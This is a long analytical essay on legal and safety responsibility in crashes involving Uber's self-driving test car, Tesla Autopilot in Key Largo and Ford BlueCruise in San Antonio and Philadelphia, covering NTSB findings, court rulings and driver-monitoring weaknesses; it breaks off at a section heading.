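Uber could also check whether its operators were watching the road, because every car had a camera pointed at them. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber should have realized it had a wider problem when so few checks caught so many people. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had won a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she usually behaved as she did that night, a supervisor would have seen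 it in a few minutes of video.

The work was also repetitive. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, which the board calls automation complacency. An operator's record of uneventful trips is therefore poor evidence that she will catch the next failure.

Uber had also removed the technical backup. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

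Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

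Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at roughly 43 mph, the top of the feature's speed range. But when the British testing organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. So the factory system would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

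Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 after reversing most of these decisions. It had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command took priority, so the factory system could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also ran its new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of how safe the new software was in general, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash. But the other changes show that the original set-up was not technically necessary. Uber fixed the conflict with Volvo's brakes within nine months, though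 at first it tested only at up to 25 mph.

Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Nobody outside the company had checked the test set-up beforehand, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Under an order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company that wanted to test cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a safe state if its system failed. Arizona required no declaration if the car had an operator, and thus treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard without checking whether she could do the job.

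### Which cause comes first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and supervise the car, because her own phone had drawn her eyes away during the whole trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. (Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine.)

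Marc Green's *Death By Uber 4* argues that this order is backwards. Green, who has worked as an expert witness, agrees with almost all of the board's analysis, which is why its conclusion astonishes him. The board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. It called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Green reasons that if most people in that seat would eventually stop watching, the explanation lies with the company that designed the job.

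Green suspects that the NTSB was following an old convention in transport safety, which treats the event closest to the crash as the probable cause and anything more remote as a contributing factor. But he points out that the board applied it inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the crash, yet the board listed the crossing only as a contributing factor and did not list the software's failure at all. Green is right about this omission. The board's findings criticise the software and its braking rules at length, but where its statement of cause faults Uber, it mentions only the company's management.

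Green goes much further, claiming that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". In his view, very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because she was dark against a dark background, she appeared where nobody expected a pedestrian, and long monitoring slows people's reactions. The evidence is against him on this point. In Volvo's simulation, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact was usually enough. An operator with a foot already above the brake pedal would have had 2.5 seconds on the straight to see Herzberg and begin braking equally hard by that moment. Some attentive operators might have been too slow, but Green is right only if nearly all of them would have been.

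His objection to the order is stronger, but the board's choice can be defended. Complacency explains a wandering mind better than the use of a phone. The camera showed Vasquez taking a phone out of her backpack and placing it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so she was not responding to boredom on that trip. Uber prohibited phone use while operating a car and could dismiss people for it. The board called her 26.5-second glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". A lapse can also be typical without being excusable, as speeding is.

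Still, it is hard to find a test by which Vasquez was more to blame than Uber. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road. She would probably also have lived if Uber had left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and may well have lived if Uber had kept a second person in the car. Vasquez had the whole trip to put her phone away, but she had only seconds to notice the car's mistake, while Uber had months to think about its decisions.

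The board's recommendations come closer to Green's order than its statement of probable cause does. The board made six recommendations, two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. It asked for mandatory safety reports, a review of companies' plans before testing, and a proper safety management system at Uber. None of the six called for telling operators to pay closer attention. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked in an added statement why anyone would look at a phone 23 times in three minutes, and answered that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without trouble.

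The order matters because many readers take it as a ranking of blame. When Vasquez was sentenced, Newsday (2023) reported that the board had found her failure to be "the main cause" of the crash. Readers who see only that phrase may not suspect that anyone else was to blame. If the operator alone is blamed, she can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

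### From the decision on Uber to the operator's plea

Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family about two weeks after the crash, so the family's claims never went to a civil trial, where a jury could have examined the company's decisions.

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office was responsible for the criminal case, but it had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on charges to Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her one-page letter gave no reasons and came more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture.

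Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. This was the right question to ask about Vasquez, but prosecutors had cleared Uber before anyone answered it.

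A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the following month, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* (2020). ABC15 reported that the charge carried at least a year in prison.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury for a new finding of probable cause. In criminal law, the term means enough evidence to bring a charge, which is unrelated to how the NTSB uses it. The lawyers wrote that the jurors had not heard about automation complacency, the removal of the second operator or the disabled Volvo braking. Criminal negligence in Arizona requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers argued that the prosecution had used the wrong standard by letting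 jurors compare Vasquez with someone driving an ordinary car instead of someone monitoring an automated one.

This is a good argument, because the two tasks differ and the second makes it harder to stay alert. The lawyers went further and argued that distraction cannot be a gross deviation if it typically results from monitoring automation. That does not follow, because a reasonable operator might lose focus after an hour of uneventful driving but would not necessarily watch television.

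The defence denied that she had been watching television. Her lawyers argued in the motion that police had confused two phones. They said she was using her work phone, which was in a black case near her right knee, to follow Slack, a messaging application that Uber required operators to monitor during their shifts. The show was streaming on a phone in a gold case on the passenger seat, and they said she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed. They supported this account with data from the phones and video of her picking up the gold phone after the crash.

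If this account is right, Uber looks considerably worse, because it would have required its only operator to read messages while supervising a car at 45 mph. But the account conflicts with what Vasquez first told the NTSB, which was that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. The dispute affects how much of the blame is hers, but on either account she was looking down instead of at the road.

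Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, so the case never went to a jury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Newsday reported that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road, and that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Her lawyer also said that Uber shared the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the car without a second employee.

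The plea also meant no court ruled on the comparison her lawyers had asked for. Arizona's courts therefore did not decide in this case how much attention the criminal law can require of someone whose employer gave her a task that people are known to do badly.

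## Key Largo and the jury that divided the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and Tesla. No jury ever did this for Rafaela Vasquez and Uber. The Miami jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, George McGee, who had been reaching for his phone, and 33% on Tesla. It found Tesla partly at fault even though McGee had a clear view, working brakes and long experience of the road, which is about as much control as a supervising driver can have.

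### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home in a Tesla Model S he had owned for three months. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out which facts about the crash the two sides agreed on before trial and which they still disputed.

Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with no divider and little lighting, where people often walk and cars often stop at the roadside. McGee was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He was using Autopilot, which limited the cruise control to 45 mph on this kind of road. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering the car. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not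 brake while he was overriding it.

Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran the stop sign, crossed the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

McGee survived, so there is much less doubt about what he was doing than in the earlier Autopilot crashes. "I was looking down," he told the 911 operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

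The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no warning, and its emergency braking did not activate, although both systems could work at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and showed a visual alert, without giving a cause. The driver was looking at the floor, so the alert was of little use. Even if he had seen it, he would have had only about 150 feet in which to avoid the Tahoe.

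### Twenty-three strikeouts

After three warnings, Autopilot locked out an inattentive driver for the rest of the drive, which was called a "strikeout". But the software counted a new drive whenever the driver shifted into Park and back into Drive, so a driver could end the lockout that way.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He commuted about 100 miles between Boca Raton and Key Largo two or three times a week, with Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time, and averaged roughly one strikeout per commute. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back, and continued driving. On average, he had Autopilot running again after two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

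One missing steering-wheel reading would prove little about McGee's attention, but he collected strikeouts on trip after trip. Tesla's system had recorded that the supervising driver habitually failed to do what it required, yet the only penalty was a delay of a few minutes. Tesla did not train him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, and the court combined the cases. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first Autopilot case of its kind in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had never bought a Tesla, accepted the company's terms or ignored its warnings, so Tesla could blame McGee for the crash but not them.

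Florida has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can rely on either. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable use matters here because Tesla had not intended anyone to use Autopilot as McGee did. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the safest possible design. Florida also tells juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, so that they do not judge a 2019 car by later standards.

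The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have allowed Autopilot on Card Sound Road, which was outside its operational design domain. The owner's manual ruled out such roads and warned against using Autosteer where there might be pedestrians. As in Williston, the software recognised the type of road and limited the car's speed, but still let the driver use Autopilot. One of Tesla's experts agreed that the company could have confined Autopilot to its design domain in 2019 and had chosen not to.

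The plaintiffs also criticized the driver monitoring system. McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off alerts was irrelevant. The plaintiffs replied that this showed the flaw in measuring steering force, because the sensor registered a hand on the wheel while the driver was looking at the floor. A camera would have been more likely to detect this. Judge Beth Bloom allowed the plaintiffs' expert to present this argument to the jury. The plaintiffs are right on this point, and the Mountain View crash had already shown the same weakness.

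Their other complaint about the design, and their weakest theory, was that the car detected the obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked. One of their two main experts, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, acknowledged several likely reasons why the systems had not reacted, including the darkness, the car's speed and the angle of the Tahoe. The other, Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own.

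The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla said that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she found that reasonable people could disagree. She pointed to the name "Autopilot" and to statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, including a claim that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

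Tesla's on-screen messages told drivers to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual mentioned that risk repeatedly, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a manual normally defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The claim survived only because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to find by putting it on the car's touchscreen. That argument is weak, since McGee knew there was a manual and never looked for it.

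Bloom dismissed two other claims before the trial. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The second claim alleged a manufacturing defect, which normally means that something went wrong in making one particular item. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, but they asked her to let the claim proceed because experts had not settled how to classify mistakes in AI software. She called this argument "specious". A flaw shared by every copy of the software is therefore likely to count as a design defect in a case like this one, and the plaintiff must show what was wrong with the design.

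### Why the driver's admissions did not settle causation

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom to rule that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It had plenty of support, much of it from the plaintiffs' own experts, who accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided or lessened the collision, that people run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

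Bloom refused, because Florida law allows an injury to have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but it did not have to be the main cause. McGee's admission that he should have been watching the road was therefore compatible with their case. If Autopilot's design made drivers more likely to stop watching, his inattention was one of the ways the design caused harm.

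McGee's testimony also helped the plaintiffs. He accepted that the car could not drive itself and that he was responsible for reacting to a stop sign. But he thought of the car as a "copilot" that would help him avoid collisions, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes the first mate can take over safely.

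The plaintiffs still needed evidence that a better design would have changed what McGee did. Moore argued that if Tesla had suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout, as it should have, either McGee would have been under suspension on the night of the crash or the threat of losing Autopilot would have made him more careful. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all his later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that night. Bloom called this objection persuasive but left it to the jury, because an expert does not have to be certain. She noted that Tesla had since adopted a similar suspension policy.

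Moore based his claim about deterrence partly on what he called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. That is poor evidence of how drivers respond to suspensions, but the plaintiffs hardly needed it, because Autopilot had locked McGee out earlier on the same trip. If he had not been able to reset that lockout by shifting into Park, he would have been steering for himself at the junction. He might still have reached for the phone, but he would have had a strong reason to look up, because drivers who take their eyes off the road while steering soon start to drift, and most of them know it.

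Long before the crash, Tesla had decided where Autopilot would work and how easily a driver could reset a lockout. The concession that Tesla could do nothing about McGee's driving in the last five seconds doesn't cover those decisions.

### The verdict

In August 2025, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. According to Electrek's *tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026), this was the first major win for plaintiffs in an Autopilot wrongful death case, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

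The percentages express a judgement about blame. They do not measure how much control each side had or show which alleged defects persuaded the jurors. McGee could almost certainly have prevented the crash by looking up, and Tesla could probably have prevented it by making the lockout last. It seems reasonable to put the larger share on McGee, who broke the speed limit and took his eyes off a road he knew well. But by giving Tesla a third, the jury rejected the idea that a driver's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of responsibility for how well its design supports supervision.

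Tesla asked Bloom to set aside the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026.

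### Tesla's best case, and the replies

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called McGee "reckless in the extreme" and argued that he had overridden every safety feature in his car. For at least 20 seconds before the crash, he had a hand on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. According to Tesla, this meant he was driving the car himself, and no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

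The plaintiffs had answered this before the trial by pointing out that pressing the accelerator did not turn Autopilot off, and that the car was still steering while McGee searched for his phone. The two sides disagreed about whether the override also disabled the emergency braking, and Bloom left that to the jury. Tesla's argument is a good one about braking. A car that brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator can also be dangerous, and the display had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. But the argument does not address the complaints about the type of road or the monitoring. While McGee controlled the speed, Autosteer was doing the steering, which would otherwise have kept his eyes on the road.

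Tesla next argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Manufacturers had designed emergency braking and collision warnings to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and making them react to objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and sudden braking. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes-Benz, a Subaru and a Volvo from the 2019 model year. In the most realistic tests, a robot drove them at night towards the side of a black Tahoe at the speed McGee had been going. Tesla said none of the best cars of the time could have avoided the crash.

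Tesla also said that the software that detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", collecting data to help develop future features, and had no connection to the brakes or steering. If so, the detection does not show that the car could have stopped for the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left the test cars' driver assistance switched off, while McGee's Autopilot was on. More importantly, they said that Florida law did not require them to identify a car that would have done better, only to show that McGee's fell short of what an ordinary consumer would expect. A 2016 statement by Musk supported their case. He said that Tesla's radar would brake for anything dense, even "an alien spaceship", and that the braking would probably work better with Autopilot on. There was no evidence that McGee had heard this, but the test concerns the expectations of consumers in general.

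Tesla has the stronger argument on braking. It is hard to call a car defective for lacking an ability that no car had, even if Tesla's chief executive had oversold the car. But the state of the art is a much weaker defence against the other two theories, because the alternatives already existed. General Motors confined its Super Cruise system to suitable roads and monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, that only one of them, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it to certain roads, and that only four used cameras to monitor drivers. It added that the Cadillac needed the restriction because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

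Those numbers show what was usual in the industry, which Florida courts treat as evidence, but not proof, that a design is acceptable. They do not show that Tesla was unable to do more. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended better monitoring and limits on the roads where such systems could be used, so Tesla had known for well over a year that investigators considered the usual practice inadequate. Tesla also argued that limiting Autopilot by road would have made driving less safe by taking a safety feature away from drivers who used it properly. That could be true, but it depends on how drivers behave with Autopilot on, and Tesla had told the NTSB that it had no analysis of this.

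Tesla's strongest evidence on causation was that McGee knew he had to stop the car himself. He had driven this road dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped at the junction on those trips only because he had pressed the brake. In Tesla's view, a driver who knows this is not confused or complacent, and no warning or camera would have changed what McGee did.

The plaintiffs replied that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because McGee knew that Autopilot would not stop for the sign, and running the sign led him to the Tahoe. He probably gave no thought to parked cars when he reached for the phone. The foreseeability argument is much stronger. Earlier fatal crashes and the NTSB's reports had shown Tesla that drivers stopped paying attention, and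 its own system had flagged McGee 23 times.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business associations have backed Tesla on appeal. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict will work as an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs say the car needed driver-facing cameras and limits on where Autopilot could be used only because it had Autopilot. Tesla might therefore have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, which the Chamber argues would lead to more deaths. The Chamber adds that jurors tend to judge old designs by what has since become normal.

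The worry about hindsight is reasonable in an industry that changes this quickly. But it is also reasonable to ask more of a car with Autopilot, because a car that steers itself makes it easier for the driver to stop watching and so needs a better way to check that the driver is paying attention. The plaintiffs also denied demanding a perfect car, saying that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

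Tesla also argues that the trial was unfair because the jury heard about other crashes, Musk's predictions about future cars and the way Tesla handled the data from McGee's car. The plaintiffs had accused Tesla of withholding that data from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Tesla, Bloom had found before the trial that the company had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, yet the plaintiffs' lawyers still suggested a cover-up. If the appeals court accepts this argument, it will probably order a new trial, which would leave open whether Tesla shares responsibility for the crash.

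### The dispute over punitive damages

The punitive award makes up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and it may be the part most at risk. Florida allows punitive damages against a car manufacturer only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", and the plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Bloom let the jury decide because the NTSB had warned Tesla about drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and Tesla could have prevented this but did not. She thought a jury could find that the company had put developing its product and making profits ahead of people's lives.

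The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, argues that the award is impossible to justify when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*. In that case, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash in February 2025, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished the case because the plaintiff there was still trying to add a claim for punitive damages and had less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed. Tesla replies that the evidence at the Key Largo trial was no stronger.

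Even if punitive damages are allowed, the amount is in dispute. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, so $200 million was well within it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that the cap should apply only to Tesla's 33% share, and that the US Constitution may limit the punitive award to the same amount as that share. The difference is large:

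| Outcome on appeal | Compensatory damages owed by Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
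| Tesla is not liable | None | None | None |

Tesla has also asked for lower compensatory damages, pointing out that the jury gave both plaintiffs more than their lawyers had requested. In every row but the last, Tesla would still be partly responsible for a crash that the driver admitted he could have prevented.

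## San Antonio and Philadelphia, where a camera watched the drivers

At the Key Largo trial, the plaintiffs argued that a camera would probably have detected George McGee looking at the floor. By then, two drivers had crashed in cars with such a camera. Both were using hands-free BlueCruise mode in 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and both hit stopped vehicles at night at more than 70 mph without braking or steering. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. For the last five seconds before each crash, the driver monitoring system rated the driver as attentive.

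### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following his Ford's directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone and killed the Honda's driver. Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit in Texas, and he may have been unconscious.

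The road was dry, straight and lit. The NTSB found that the Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, which is 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. When police arrived, one of the Honda's hazard lights was flashing, and a stretched bulb filament showed that a brake or parking light had been on at impact. But it was hard to tell that the Honda wasn't moving. On a nearly empty highway at night, the main clue is that a stopped car keeps growing larger in the windshield, and a driver has to watch it for a while to notice.

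The Ford driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so he knew it well. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road but might have glanced at the navigation screen. Investigators never obtained the records of a second phone he carried, so phone use may also have played a part.

BlueCruise detected that he was looking away and gave him a visual alert and a chime 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. Each alert meant that he had looked away from the road for at least five straight seconds, so he was looking away when the Honda came into view. After the second alert he still had about 875 feet, which is plenty for a driver who looks up and keeps looking. He evidently looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but he soon went back to the screen.

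### How a brief glance reset the timer

The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The distances in the table assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of glance | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Console screen | 1.4 seconds | 550 feet |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 395 feet |
| 3.2 | Console screen | 1.6 seconds | 350 feet |
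| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| 1.2 | Console screen | 1.0 second | 130 feet |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 20 feet |

The driver spent one second of the five looking at the road. But in most situations, looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset Ford's five-second timer. His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never got more than a third of the way to an alert. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

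Under this rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 could spend 96% of a trip looking away from the road and never get an alert.

Each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest single glance away from the road that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend. But the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and his looks at the road were too short for him to tell that the Honda was stopped. By the second of these looks at the road, the Ford was too close to stop even if he had immediately braked as hard as possible.

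This resembles Williston, where the driver could satisfy Autopilot by touching the wheel and then letting go. But the San Antonio driver was probably not trying to fool the system. Drivers routinely alternate between the road and a map, and the map was on the car's own screen. The NTSB says his disengagement fell within the limits of Ford's monitoring, and contrasts it with intentional misuse in Philadelphia. The case against him is therefore weaker than the one against the Mountain View driver, who was probably playing a game. But the San Antonio driver still ignored the purpose of two alerts in half a minute.

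### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at about 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Both of the other drivers died; one was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

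The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis at some point. Newsday reported that prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

BlueCruise alerted the driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash, and recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds after the alert. For the last five seconds before the crash, it recorded her looking straight ahead and rated her as attentive with high confidence. The camera also saved one photograph, from two seconds before impact, which shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, facing forward, and holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

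### The phone test

In November 2024, investigators tested whether BlueCruise would have alerted a driver looking at a phone in that position. They used another 2022 Mach-E, parked at a Ford facility, with a display showing how the monitoring system classified the driver's gaze. A man sat in the posture from the photograph and looked in turn at markers on the windshield, markers just below it, and a phone held at the top of the wheel.

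When he looked at the phone, held either upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as on the windshield, which counts as watching the road. Without the phone, it correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. It also classified looks just below the windshield correctly, except in one case where the reading switched back and forth.

The camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't detect anything between the wheel and the windshield. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held high enough lies in the same direction as the road.

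The test used one driver in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It establishes that Ford's system had this blind spot, but it cannot show that she was reading a phone. The object in the photograph is only partly visible. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone to check for other uses. The NTSB considers phone use likely, which seems fair.

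She may instead have been looking at the road but too drunk to react. In that case, the camera correctly detected where her eyes were pointed, but the system still wrongly rated her as attentive. Ford had designed it to detect distraction but not impairment. Monitoring her steering force might not have helped either, because her forearms were resting on the wheel.

### The drivers who avoided the stopped cars

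In both crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford had just avoided the stopped vehicle that the Ford then hit. This evidence is useful because people in a real emergency, unlike test volunteers, do not know a hazard is coming.

Another driver's escape is more convincing evidence in San Antonio. A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze, travelling at 65 to 70 mph by her own estimate, came up on the Honda in the center lane and moved right, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. Between 5 and 15 seconds later, she saw the Ford hit the Honda in her mirror. The Ford was far enough behind her that its driver's view of the Honda was not blocked by her car until the last moment. Her escape therefore supports the finding that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

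But she only narrowly missed the Honda, and she was about to take the next exit, so she may already have been preparing to move right. More importantly, she was driving the car herself, and it did not have cruise control. Her case shows what an attentive driver could do on that road, but not how likely a person is to stay attentive while a car steers and controls its own speed.

In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. So the stopped cars were visible in time for her to miss them, but not to do so safely. The NTSB does not know how fast she was going before she swerved. The driver of a Toyota Corolla in the center lane also noticed a stopped car with its hazard lights on, but he did not have to avoid it.

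The Genesis may also have blocked the Ford driver's view. The road curved, and the NTSB calculated that with no traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet, which is about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The driver may well have had less than 5 seconds, but nobody knows when the Genesis moved out of the way because the Ford's BlueCruise module recorded only the last two seconds.

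The NTSB nevertheless concluded that she had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. Its reasoning refers to an attentive driver going at the speed limit, and she was going 72 mph, 27 mph over the limit. Holding her to the limit is fair when assigning blame, since she was free to slow down. But the finding does not show that an attentive driver at her speed could have avoided the Elantra.

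### Why neither car braked

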